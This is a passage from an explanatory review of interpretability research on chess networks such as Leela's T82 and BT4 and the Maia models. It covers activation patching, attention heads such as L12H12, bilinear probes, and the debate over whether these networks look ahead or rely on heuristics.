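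To remove easy puzzles, the team used a far weaker Leela network called Little Demon 2. They dropped a puzzle if Little Demon 2 gave more than 10% probability to any of the moves the player has to find. They also dropped it if T82 gave any of those moves less than 50%, because when T82 gets a puzzle wrong, there is no way to know which of the many mistaken lines to look for. Finally, Little Demon 2 had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply is fairly obvious and the 3rd move doesn't depend on which of several replies the opponent picks. About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set.

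The team also used Little Demon 2, a weak network, to choose the altered positions for activation patching. They generated candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept those that brought T82's probability for that move below 10% but lowered Little Demon 2's log-odds by no more than 0.2 (for example, from 50% to 45%). They discarded any that clearly improved the player's position, because these often made another move extremely good, for instance by putting the enemy queen where the player could take it. From the rest, they took the one that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities the least.

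In the example, the alteration is on h6. This square is between h4 and the black king, so any piece there blocks the rook's check. The knight sacrifice then fails, but Little Demon 2's probabilities hardly change. The researchers set all these cut-offs by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them to improve the results.

### The square where the rook will land

For each puzzle, the researchers patched T82's activations one square and one layer at a time. In the example, the square with the largest effect in early layers is h6, the only square where the two inputs differ. In late layers it is g6, where the policy head reads the score of the knight move. Both results follow from how the network is built. In the middle layers, though, it is h4, where the rook will land two moves later.

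The same pattern holds on average over the whole set. At layer 10, patching the 3rd move's landing square lowers the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88, enough to cut its probability from 50% to 13%. The researchers compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered one and the landing squares of the 1st and 3rd moves. Those largest effects average only 0.55, enough to cut the probability from 50% to 37%. The comparison favours the other squares, since the largest of 61 effects will often be fairly large by chance.

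In the example, h4 is the same in both positions. If swapping its activations changes the choice of move, T82 must have stored information there that depends on h6. Patching does not reveal what that information is. It could be about a future move and its consequence (a rook on h4 gives mate) or about the present board (the file above h4 is open). The second reading does not easily explain why the effect is concentrated on the landing square, because other squares on the same file are just as open. A heuristic could still single out h4 if it also took into account which squares the rook can reach.

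The square that the rook leaves matters much less than the square where it lands, and Jenner and colleagues are not certain why. They also found no comparable effect for the opponent's reply, even in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square from the other moves. One explanation they offer is that missing the opponent's best reply would not make the network rate the first move lower. If T82 did not account for the pawn taking the knight, it would rate the knight move at least as highly as before.

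### How the information gets back to the first move

Whatever T82 stores at h4 can affect the score of the knight move only if attention heads carry it to g6 or the knight's starting square. The researchers patched the outputs of all 360 heads one at a time, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other.

In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of the 4,096 weights in L12H12's table carried information from the 3rd move's landing square to the 1st move's. In the example, this is the weight from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information backward in time.

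They then set just this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. T82 uses about 1.5 million such weights in one forward pass, yet one of them can decide the choice of move. L12H12's depth also fits, because h4 matters most around layers 10 and 11 and g6 dominates after layer 12. But in most puzzles, zeroing the weight lowered the log-odds by less than 1.5, so L12H12 is probably only one of several routes.

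To use the rook's arrival on h4, the network must first compute what a rook could do there. Jenner and colleagues found piece-movement heads that seem suited to this. In each one, a square takes in information mostly from the squares that a particular piece could reach from it. Inspecting the weights by eye, they counted 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers.

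To test whether these heads work out the consequences of the 3rd move, the researchers blocked the information leaving that move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes the move. In the example, they blocked everything leaving h4 in the rook heads except the connection to d4, so that the network could still represent the rook's move but not its effects. They used puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the 3rd move, where there is more left to work out. In 60% of these puzzles, the log-odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

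This effect is broader than L12H12's, but the intervention is also cruder because it removes weights in more than 20 heads at once. The controls make it hard to attribute the loss to general damage. They do not show that these heads compute only the consequences of future moves, and Jenner and colleagues expect the same heads to have many simpler uses.

### Reading the 3rd move from the activations

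Patching and ablation show that the landing square matters but not that T82 encodes the move itself. For this the researchers trained a probe that looks at two squares at a time:

$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\left((\mathbf{h}^{L}_{y})^{\top}U^{\top}V\,\mathbf{h}^{L}_{t_1}+c\right)$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the landing squares of the first and third moves, $\mathbf{h}^{L}_{y}$ is the list of 768 activations for square $y$ after layer $L$, and $c$ is a learned constant. The learned matrices $U$ and $V$ each reduce a square's activations to 32 numbers. The probe multiplies the 32 numbers for g6 by those for each square on the board, adds up the products, and turns the 64 sums into probabilities. The probe is called bilinear because it is linear in each of the two squares' activations. Attention heads compute their weights in a similar way, and the researchers chose this form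 because of what they had seen in L12H12. A second probe of the same kind finds the square the piece leaves.

After layer 12, the probe finds the 3rd move's landing square in 92% of test puzzles. The same kind of probe trained on a copy of T82 with random parameters is right in 15%. Guessing among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so the layout of the pieces gives some clue, but most of the accuracy depends on what T82 learned. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the analysis on 23,601 solved puzzles and reached 90%. They also found similar signs of look-ahead in puzzles that the network fails.

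The probe could not predict the 3rd move in every position, because in many positions that move depends on a reply that nobody can foresee. Its evidence is also correlational, and attempts to show that what it detects affects the network's choice of move have had little success. In *38.3*, a podcast interview (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations to remove the future move often spoils T82's play, but that other changes of a similar size do as much damage. The team also had not shown that adding a direction from the probe could make T82 switch to a different move.

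### How much of Leela's play this covers

In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the 1st move, as in the example, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece. The figure for the original set is 47%. The effects are generally much weaker in the other 17% of the puzzles. For L12H12 the result reverses there, and the 4,095 other weights together matter more than the one from the 3rd move's square to the 1st. Jenner and colleagues suggest that some of the parts they identified may specialise in sacrifices.

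The effects are inconsistent even among the selected puzzles. Jenner told Filan that a very small intervention often cuts the best move's probability from 50% or 60% to about 10%, but in other puzzles it does nothing. The team examined some of these exceptions by hand and could often explain why they occurred, but Jenner conceded that others need not find those explanations convincing.

The mechanisms also seem much rarer in ordinary play. In the comments on a post about the study, Jenner wrote that this was the team's informal impression of random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in such positions, which add up over a game. Jenner guesses that look-ahead always runs to some extent, because it would be hard for a network to switch off part of its computation, but that heuristics are often enough to determine the move. Nobody has measured this. The experiments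 support the claim that T82 looks ahead in some hard tactical positions, but they don't show how much of its play depends on look-ahead.

### Longer lines and different patterns

Since sacrifices gave different results from other puzzles, averages over all puzzles may hide several distinct behaviours. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz sorted the puzzles by where the moves land. Each move gets a digit for its landing square, and a new square gets the next unused digit. The knight sacrifice has the pattern 112, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. There are four patterns of three moves in which the opponent's reply or the follow-up could matter:

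| Pattern | What happens | Effect of patching the 3rd move's square | Attention heads that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Largest | L12H12 |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Smaller | None stands out |
| 122 | The player captures the piece with which the opponent replied | Smallest | None stands out |
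| 111 | All three moves land on one square | Cannot be separated from that of the 1st move | L11H10 and L11H13 |

The head that Jenner and colleagues singled out therefore matters mainly for one pattern. It matters more when the line ends in checkmate, so the knight sacrifice is a nearly ideal case for it. In puzzles with the pattern 123, patching the 3rd move's square still has an effect, but no single head accounts for the effect.

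Cruz then tested longer lines. The original puzzles were enough for five-move lines, but for seven-move lines he built a set of about 2,200 puzzles and had to relax the filters, for example by allowing Little Demon 2 to give the first move a probability of up to 20%. The signs of look-ahead weaken with distance. Patching the 5th move's square has a noticeable effect for most patterns, but patching the 7th's has only a small one. A probe can still find the 7th move's square, but only slightly better than a probe on a network with random parameters. Cruz concludes that T82 can look about seven moves ahead, which is the player's fourth turn.

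The size of the effect at the 5th move depends on the moves just before it, and the patterns rank in the same order as in the table. The effect is strong for 11223, where the opponent captures the piece that made the 3rd move and the player then moves elsewhere. It is moderate for 11234 and hardly visible for 11233, where the 5th move captures the piece that made the 4th. Moves 3 to 5 thus behave like moves 1 to 3. In 11223, L12H12 also carries information directly from the 5th move's square to the 1st move's.

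This regularity is some of the better evidence for a general mechanism. If T82 had learned a separate rule for each combination, we would have little reason to expect the same ordering to reappear two moves later. But Cruz proposed the ordering after seeing these results, so it still needs a test on new data. It also has exceptions. In the pattern 12334, L12H12 should mainly carry information from the 5th move's square, but it carries it from the 3rd move's square instead. For the 7th move, the ordering holds only partly.

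Other heads are also specialised. L12H17 works similarly to L12H12 but matters only in longer lines, and more in those that do not end in mate. L13H3 contributes a little in certain five-move patterns. L11H10 and L11H13 matter when a sequence of captures takes place on one square, but zeroing individual weights in these two heads has little effect, so it is unclear what they do. This specialisation is consistent with a network that looks ahead using whatever parts training happened to produce, but also with a collection of tactical rules, each with its own mechanism.

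Cruz found that patching the squares of the 2nd and 4th moves, which are the opponent's, has no significant direct effect when those squares differ from the player's. This agrees with the earlier study. Yet a probe can predict both moves well from the activations, although it is less accurate on the 4th than on the player's own 5th. T82 apparently encodes the opponent's replies, but nobody has shown how it uses them.

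### Two good lines at once

Each experiment so far has followed a single line of play, but internal search compares several. Cruz therefore looked for puzzles in which T82 does not clearly favor either of two first moves, which he called A and B.

Of about 4 million Lichess puzzles, 609 met all the conditions. T82 had to give both first moves a probability of at least 30%, and each later move in the two lines at least 70%. One line had to be the principal variation, be exactly three moves long, and not end in mate, because T82 seems to treat mates differently. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and the altered position had to spoil both lines.

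Patching the square where B's first move lands consistently makes T82 more likely to play A, and vice versa. More interestingly, patching the square of B's third move often makes T82 more likely to play A's first move. The samples are small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each of the four combinations of patterns that Cruz reports, and the effect varies between combinations. It is clearest for the patterns in which L12H12 is active. Still, it suggests that T82 represents both continuations in the same forward pass and that each affects the choice.

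This result would appear even if T82 scored each first move separately and never compared the two lines, because with softmax, lowering one move's score raises the probability of all the others. Suppose A and B each have 45% and the remaining moves share 10%. If patching lowers B's score by 1, A rises to 63% even though its own score is unchanged. The ablations of L12H12 also suggest that T82 handles the lines separately. In these puzzles, the head carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square within each line, with no significant exchange between the lines.

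A network that scores moves separately could still be searching internally. The comparing network in the earlier example also predicts a result for each move separately and leaves the comparison to softmax. This counts as comparing results because all the scores measure how the game is likely to end. The two-line experiment doesn't test whether T82's scores do the same.

### Is this internal search?

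When a player can choose between continuations, a search should value the position by the best one, so losing one of two equally good continuations should not lower the evaluation. Jenner told Filan that his team once tested this on puzzles with two different first moves that both lead to mate. When they disrupted one of the mates, T82's evaluation stayed high. When they disrupted both, it dropped by more than the two separate effects added together. Both results are what we would expect if the network took the maximum. But the team tried the test on only a few puzzles, found no good way to collect more and never published it.

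Cruz faced the same shortage. He found no puzzles among 4 million that had the pattern 112 and in which T82's top two moves both led to mate on the player's next turn, so he composed some by hand. In these, L12H12 also carried information between the two lines, from the 3rd move of one to the 1st move of the other. This could mean that the head compares the lines, or only that the positions were unlike any in its training. T82 did not always choose one of the mates, even in fairly simple examples.

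In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) reported what they call parallel reasoning in Leela, which they say is consistent with the design of its policy head. This fits the picture of T82 processing several lines side by side, but that is again not the same as comparing them.

Research on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, suggests what stronger evidence would look like. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a network that plays the game. They found the activations that store its planned pushes and the parameters that extend a plan forward from a box and backward from a target. They also found that negative values can spread back along a plan and erase its last few steps, after which another plan takes over. Nobody has described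 T82's computation in comparable detail. In particular, no experiment has shown it starting on one line, rejecting it because of how it ends, and switching to another.

Cruz also acknowledges that his experiments cannot settle whether T82 plans at all or relies on sophisticated pattern matching. A commenter on Jenner's post had raised the same objection to the original study. If T82 has learned a detailed pattern for the knight sacrifice, the state of h4 is part of that pattern, so disturbing h4 would do damage whether or not T82 plans.

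### A line of play without a score

Even if T82 looks ahead, it may not estimate how good a line is. A network that traced the knight sacrifice to mate and added a fixed bonus to the knight move's score would give much the same results. Patching h4 would lower that score, some attention head would have to carry the information to g6, and a probe could read the rook's move from the activations.

Puzzles are a poor way to tell such a bonus from an estimate. Each has only one move that keeps the advantage, so the network only has to distinguish a line that works from one that doesn't. An estimate would also have to give more weight to a line that wins a rook than to one that wins a pawn, and more to winning a pawn than to a draw. Cruz's two-line puzzles don't test for this either, because he chose positions in which T82 rated the two first moves about equally.

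Jenner told Filan that the experiments are consistent with at least two algorithms. The network might start from an attractive future move, such as the mate on h4, and look for a way to prepare it. Or it might consider several present moves, work out a good continuation for each, and use those continuations to evaluate the moves. Only the second algorithm needs an estimate for every candidate move. In the post, Jenner describes a third possibility, in which the network examines one promising line and, if that line fails, falls back on a safe move it hasn't examined.

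The value head provides the closest link between look-ahead and winning. Jenner and colleagues repeated their interventions, measuring the value head's win probability instead of the probability of the correct move, and found similar results. Ablating L12H12, for example, lowers the log-odds of a win by 0.49, which would reduce a 50% chance of winning to 38%. So what T82 computes about future moves affects its estimate of the result as well as its choice of move. But the policy head does not receive that estimate, so the two heads may use the same information about the line for separate purposes. They also differ in how much they depend on L14H3, an attention head in the last layers, which is very important for the value head but does not stand out for the policy head.

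Jenner does not expect to find a compact representation of the goal in Leela. Jenner argues in the post that even a network with real internal search could judge its lines by many chess-specific rules, without representing the objective of winning anywhere. When a commenter suggested using such methods to uncover an AI system's plans, Jenner replied that the results so far could not even show whether Leela is "trying" to win or pursuing another objective that usually goes along with winning.

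## The case that the network relies on many separate heuristics

Both sides agree that Leela's networks store a great deal of chess knowledge. Jenner expects most of their parameters to hold knowledge and patterns rather than clean algorithms. Supporters of the heuristics view go further and argue that stored patterns could also explain the results that look like look-ahead. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by the pseudonymous writer p.b. on the forum LessWrong, is the most detailed defence of this view.

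### Patterns that span several moves

A network might first learn that the knight sacrifice on g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook can reach the edge of the board. This rule sometimes fails, so training adds exceptions. The sacrifice doesn't work if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. After enough exceptions, the rule depends on h4, h6 and the rook's route, so disturbing h4 would affect the rule just as it would affect look-ahead. p.b. calls this a multi-move pattern and argues that it fits all the evidence from T82.

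A look-ahead algorithm should handle unfamiliar positions better than stored patterns do, because it can apply the same steps to new inputs. A network that had learned one would therefore need less data than a network that stores patterns, which must be trained on many versions of each. p.b. predicted in an exchange with Jenner that a network would be unable to find a tactic that was missing from its training data. A network that acquired a search algorithm should also reach a point after which much of its stored knowledge is unnecessary and training removes it. This happens in some small networks trained on toy tasks, but p.b. doubts that it has happened in Leela.

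Jenner doesn't see such a clear boundary. A rule for this sacrifice could be widened to cover its mirror image on the other side of the board, then any piece that lands on g6, then all mates by a rook, then mates by a bishop. Each step makes the rule less like a memorised pattern and more like a general procedure. Jenner places Leela far from both a look-up table and a brute-force search, and cites attention heads that do similar work in many different positions. However, Cruz found that L12H12, the most important of these heads, matters mainly for one pattern of moves. This finding puts Leela somewhat closer to p.b.'s end of the spectrum.

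This distinction matters less for whether the network plays to win, because even real look-ahead can work without estimating the game's result.

### Finding the move without expecting to win

While reading the code from the look-ahead study, p.b. noticed that the value head could be used to test whether the network has found a mate. If the policy head picks the first move of a mating combination because the network has found the mate, the value head should rate a win as nearly certain. If the policy head picks the move only because it looks right, the value head might give a much lower estimate.

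The test used chess compositions, which are positions that people invent as problems. They look unlike positions from ordinary games, and their composers try to make the solution hard to guess. p.b. collected 193,704 of them from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition, and removed those with invented rules or with solutions that Stockfish did not confirm, which left 54,424. In many of these, White is winning easily and the hard part is finding the fastest mate, which Leela was never trained to do. So p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 are mates in fewer than ten moves, counting only White's turns.

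The policy head chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. White has a forced win in all of them, so an accurate estimate of White's chance of winning would be close to 100%. The value head's estimate averaged only about 40% in the problems the policy head solved, whatever the length of the mate, and about 30% in those it missed. The estimate also depended heavily on material. When White had far fewer pieces, the average fell to about zero, even in problems where the policy head had found the winning move.

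A rough calculation suggests that look-ahead accounts for few of the network's solutions to these problems. If the value head gives a 100% chance of winning whenever the network has found the mate, and averages 30% otherwise, then an average of 40% would mean that the network had found the mate in only one in seven of the problems it solved. The share may be even lower, because the solved problems may simply have been ones in which White's position looked better.

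The calculation assumes that a mate found anywhere in the network would reach the value head, but the policy head might use information that the value head doesn't. In the puzzles of Jenner and colleagues, interfering with L12H12 affected both outputs, so the assumption is reasonable there. Nobody has reported the same experiment on compositions.

In reply to the post, Jenner suggested that the compositions were too hard, and that Leela often got the first move right by luck because a natural-looking move happened to be correct. The look-ahead study had tried to avoid this by dropping puzzles that the weak network Little Demon 2 could solve. Jenner predicted that on p.b.'s problems, Little Demon 2 would give the correct first move a fair probability, Leela would be less confident than on the study's puzzles and would often go wrong later in the line, and the study's interventions would have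 smaller effects. Jenner offered to test these predictions if p.b. shared the data. p.b. had also considered filtering with a weaker network, but expected critics to object that puzzles chosen because small transformers fail them would naturally be hard for larger ones.

The two ended up with fairly similar views. In the post, p.b. concedes that the results also fit a mixture in which patterns account for most of the skill and look-ahead occasionally helps, but still rules out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of Leela's skill. Jenner finds it quite plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part, but thinks that such unusual puzzles can't rule out a larger one. That seems right, because the test shows that the policy head can choose a winning move while the value head underestimates the position, but not how the network evaluates the position after each candidate move.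 The value head gives only one estimate for the position as a whole.

### Do longer mates get harder?

Longer mates are harder for people and search engines because they require more calculation, but Leela solved the longer mates in p.b.'s problems more often than the shorter ones. The post's explanation is that composers of short problems have fewer moves to work with, so they make the first move surprising. This would make short problems especially hard for a network that picks natural-looking moves.

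The result doesn't hold for ordinary puzzles. Lin and colleagues tested BT4, the stronger successor to T82, on mate puzzles from Lichess, again without external search.

| Length of mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by BT4 | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |

Here accuracy falls as combinations get longer, which is expected if the network looks ahead and sometimes makes mistakes along the way. But a network that relies on patterns would also do worse, because a longer combination has more conditions to satisfy and any particular version of it is rarer in training. Neither result distinguishes between the two views, and p.b.'s depth test reflects how composers work more than how Leela does.

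### Removing positions from the training data

As p.b. acknowledges, a clear proof that a network does not search would require control over its training data. One experiment on a different network comes close to this. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's preferred move. They removed from the training data every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece, and they made up less than half a percent of the data.

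The network then had to solve puzzles of this kind. It found the whole solution in 54.7% of them, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles, and 99.6% of its moves were legal, although nothing forced them to be. One would expect a larger drop if it had stored patterns tied to an exact set of pieces. But Mészáros and colleagues removed a kind of material rather than a tactic. A fork works the same way with a third queen on the board, so p.b.'s prediction remains untested.

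The network played much worse in stranger positions. On boards with two to four white rooks and up to fifteen white knights, about 90% of its moves were still legal, but it chose Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time. Part of the drop is because such boards have many good moves, but the network's choice was among Stockfish's ten best only 14% of the time. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces, the network adapted to some extent but played worse than engines with an explicit search. Its knowledge therefore generalises well beyond memorised positions, but not as far as a real search would. This fits Jenner's spectrum better than a sharp division between patterns and algorithms.

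### Breaking the network into features

If a network relies on many heuristics, it should be possible to find some of them. A single activation is a poor place to look, because it usually responds to several unrelated things. Lin and colleagues therefore broke BT4's computation into features, units that respond to something more specific, such as an enemy knight or the squares a bishop can reach. Each of BT4's 15 layers has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. The method works on both:

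1. For each part of each layer, the researchers train a substitute that reproduces its output as a sum of features. It has 16,384 features to choose from but may use only 30 on any one square, which pushes each feature toward a narrow meaning.
2. They look at the boards on which a feature is most active, guess what it represents, and for a selection of features write the guess down as a rule and check how often the feature obeys it.
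3. They run the original network again with one feature's contribution subtracted and measure how much the probability of a given move changes.
4. They keep the features that affect that move most and link those that affect one another. They call the result the move's reasoning pathway.

The substitutes capture more than 60% of the variation in each part's output, but not all of it, so these pathways leave out some of the computation. The substitutes are least accurate for attention in the middle layers.

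### A mate that depends on an irrelevant pawn

The main example is a position in which White can give checkmate in one move. The queen on h3 captures the pawn on h7 (Qxh7+), and the black king can't take the queen because White's bishop on d3 protects it. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. It gives a slightly higher probability to a pawn capture with check on g7, and nearly as much to a queen capture on d7.

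Some of the influences on Qxh7+ make good sense. Three attention features carry information from d3 to h7 about the bishop. When Lin and colleagues subtracted these features at twice their normal strength, the probability of the mate fell to 0.7%. Another feature marks squares that the black rook on f7 defends along its row. It is active on g7, where a black knight blocks the rook, but not on h7. Copying it to h7, as if the rook defended that square, lowered the probability of the mate to 9.3%.

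Third, removing White's g2 pawn from the board, or just switching off the feature that detects it, makes BT4 choose the mate with confidence, even though the pawn plays no part in the mate.

| | Queen takes h7 (mate) | Pawn takes g7 | Queen takes d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 28.8% | 35.8% | 26.1% |
| Pawn on g2 removed from the board | 91.7% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Feature for the pawn on g2 switched off | 90.6% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

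Lin and colleagues think the network gives too much weight to defence. The g2 pawn protects White's queen. Without the pawn's feature, a later feature that tends to be stronger when the queen is protected drops by 37%, and they infer that the network then prefers to move the queen out of danger. This can explain only a small part of the change, because suppressing the later feature directly raised the probabilities of the two queen moves by only 3.6 and 2.0 percentage points. A general preference for moving the queen also would not explain why the capture on d7 almost disappears.

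Whatever the exact cause, the example supports the heuristics view. Checkmate ends the game, so White's defences no longer matter, and a network that had computed this would ignore the g2 pawn when scoring the mate. BT4 instead seems to combine many considerations, some irrelevant, and the resulting score is wrong. Sandmann and colleagues found something similar in T82, whose last layers sometimes replace a solution from an earlier layer with a more cautious move.

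But this is a single position, and BT4 solves 99.6% of mates in one. The example is also weaker evidence if the other two captures win easily. A network that compared chances of winning would then rate the mate little higher than those captures, and the pawn on g2 might matter because they need it. Repeating the experiment on mates where every other move loses would settle this.

### What the policy head would play at each layer

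Sandmann and colleagues gave T82's policy head the activations from earlier layers, with the contributions of all later layers set to zero. This shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. In one mate-in-two position, a queen move ranked first before any information had passed between squares. The top move was then a capture in the early layers, a check at layer 9, and a quiet rook move at layer 12. The winning knight sacrifice ranked first only in the final output.

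This progression looks like a series of increasingly refined rules of thumb. But it is weaker evidence against look-ahead than it seems, because the policy head would not yet show a follow-up move that an early layer had stored on squares other than those where the knight starts and lands.

### Separate features for separate moves

Lin and colleagues also measured how much the network's two favourite moves have in common. For each move they took the 100 most influential features, then divided the number of features in both sets by the number in either. On average, the result was 7.05%, which means that roughly 13 of the 100 features were the same. The figure depends on how certain the network is:

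| Positions | Overlap between the top two moves |
|---|---|
| All | 7.05% |
| Confident (probabilities differ by at least 80 points) | 1.63% |
| Undecided (probabilities differ by at most 20 points) | 8.39% |
| Both moves start on the same square | 13.7% |
| Randomly chosen features, for comparison | 0.17% |

The two sets of features also have little effect on each other. In confident positions, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, but later features for the other move by 1.8%.

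This is what one would expect from separate heuristics, such as the pattern network's two rules, which score different moves independently.

Parallel look-ahead would also produce low overlap. Two lines of play usually involve different pieces and squares, so a network that followed each line separately would use mostly different features for each. Lin and colleagues report this kind of parallel reasoning, and the network that compares lines would look much the same. The low overlap counts mainly against sequential search, in which a bad outcome in one line prompts the network to try another, because features for the first move should then strongly affect those for the second.

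Low overlap may also overstate the number of different rules. Lin and colleagues label each active feature by its square as well as its type. If their count follows these labels, the same rule applied on two squares counts as two features. The higher overlap for moves from the same square would fit this.

The same method also found look-ahead. In a position with the familiar knight sacrifice on g6, BT4 has active features for a rook attack on h4, and an attention feature in the last layer carries this information back to g6. Another feature marks squares where an enemy rook or queen could give check within two moves, with at most two pieces in the way. This feature contains some information about future moves, though a chess player might call it a heuristic about threats. BT4 seems to use both heuristics and look-ahead, and features like this one make the two hard to separate.

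### Features for winning and losing positions

Two features in BT4's last layer track who is winning. One tends to be active all over the board when the network's predicted result is above +0.8, and the other when it is below −0.8. For rules like these, precision is the share of a feature's activity that fits the rule, and recall is the share of cases covered by the rule in which the feature is active.

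| Feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted result above +0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Predicted result below −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

The network usually predicts a win when the first feature is active, but many of its win predictions occur when the feature is inactive. Other features presumably account for those predictions.

These two features are the most direct sign so far of an internal estimate of winning in a Leela network, outside the value head. They pass the test for being encoded, but they describe the whole position rather than a specific move. Lin and colleagues do not report switching the features off or strengthening them, so their effect on the chosen move is unknown. Because the last layer feeds both heads, the features may serve only the value head. The researchers could test this with their own method, by subtracting each feature and checking whether the ranking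 of moves changes.

### What networks trained on human games can add

Some of the clearest examples of heuristics come from Maia-3, a family of networks trained to predict the moves people play. Monroe and colleagues trained them on blitz games (a few minutes per player) from Lichess and gave them the players' ratings as an input, so a researcher can make the same network play like a beginner or a strong player by changing one number.

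Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used this to see where in the network the important computation happens. Litman removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn, recorded how much the score of a move changed, and computed the average depth of the effect:

$$\text{depth}=\frac{\sum_{l} l\, m_l}{\sum_{l} m_l}$$

Here $m_l$ is the total size of the changes from removing the heads in layer $l$. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved this average 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper for forks of king and queen, in a network with only eight layers, and the shift was largest for knight forks. One early head contributed about the same at every rating, while two later heads became four to eight times as important for knight forks. One of these later heads seems to link a valuable piece to squares from which a knight could attack both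 it and another piece.

If the higher settings calculated further ahead, one might expect a greater shift for longer mates. Litman measured how much further a puzzle's solution shifted than the best other move in the same position. The extra shift was 0.154 layers for mates in one, 0.098 for mates in two and 0.115 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. For sacrifices it was close to zero. The extra shift depended on the kind of tactic rather than the length of the solution, which fits specialised heuristics better than a general calculating procedure. But the average depth does not measure how many moves ahead a network calculates. In T82, L12H12 can carry information from the 5th move as well as the 3rd, so a longer line doesn't necessarily need deeper layers.

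A heuristic can easily be mistaken for something more general. In *Fork around and find out part 3* (2026), Litman examined an attention head in the smallest Maia-3 network that seemed to detect forks. Removing it lowered the score of knight forks by 2.78 on average, while no other head in that layer changed the score by more than 0.14. But when a pawn made the same kind of fork, removing the head had almost no effect. Further tests showed that the head's effect on a knight move depends on the threats the move makes. It raises the score of moves that make real threats and lowers the score of moves that make empty ones, such as an attack on a well-defended rook. It most strongly lowers the score of knight moves that achieve nothing.

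Litman calls this head a knight move auditor. It comes close to a textbook heuristic because it makes one kind of judgement about one piece and shows no sign of following a line of play. Part of the evidence is somewhat circular, because in some of the tests a "good" move was the network's own first choice. A head that strongly influences that choice will tend to support "good" moves whatever it computes. The comparison with pawn forks does not have this problem.

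Maia-2, an earlier network of the same kind, shows that weak play does not always come from missing knowledge. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions where it blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate at every rating. The researchers then retrained a separate copy of the last layer, which turns the activations into move scores, for each concept. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. Copies trained for one concept gave a much smaller gain on positions involving other concepts. This suggests that the network links each concept to moves separately, although training each copy on a single concept would itself encourage that separation.

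These findings don't show that Leela's networks also work mainly by heuristics. Maia-3 and the newest Leela networks share an architecture, but the Maia networks learn to copy human moves, including the bad ones, while Leela's policy head learns to copy the results of a search. People playing blitz have little time to calculate, and a network that always looked for the best result would predict a beginner's moves badly. Training on human games therefore does less to reward looking ahead or choosing moves by their expected result. The lesson about method carries over better. A head that looks like a detector for a tactic may turn out to follow a narrower rule once a researcher tries the same tactic with another piece, so the heads that seem to support look-ahead in Leela are worth checking in the same way.

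## Does finding a concept with a probe show that the network uses it?

Supporters of all three views can accept the probe results of McGrath and colleagues, but they disagree about what the results mean. If a network's layers encode king safety and the likely result of the game, a supporter of the evaluation view will expect the network to use this information to choose its moves. A supporter of the heuristics view can reply that the information may affect only the value head, or nothing at all. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, recommends using probes only to suggest which parts of a network might matter, and then testing those suggestions by intervening on the network.

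### How a probe can find what the network ignores

A chess concept such as king safety can be computed from the position, so if a layer's activations preserve the whole position, they contain everything needed to work out king safety, even if the network never does so. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough examples can then learn the concept by itself. In the extreme case, the probe could reconstruct the board from the activations and run Stockfish's evaluation function on it, and its perfect score would not be evidence of how the network plays.

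A probe can also succeed by detecting a feature that is correlated with the concept. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) probed activations that contained such a feature but not the concept itself. The probes still beat chance, and they scored higher when the correlation was stronger.

Even if the activations encode the concept, the network may not use it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes an experiment in which researchers trained language networks on data where a certain property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still predict the property.

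### A win-probability probe that only counts pieces

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict from one layer's activations whether the player to move will win. The test set has 1,000 positions, none from drawn games, and the player to move wins half of them. In 800 positions one player has more material, and that player wins 90% of the time. In the other 200, material is level.

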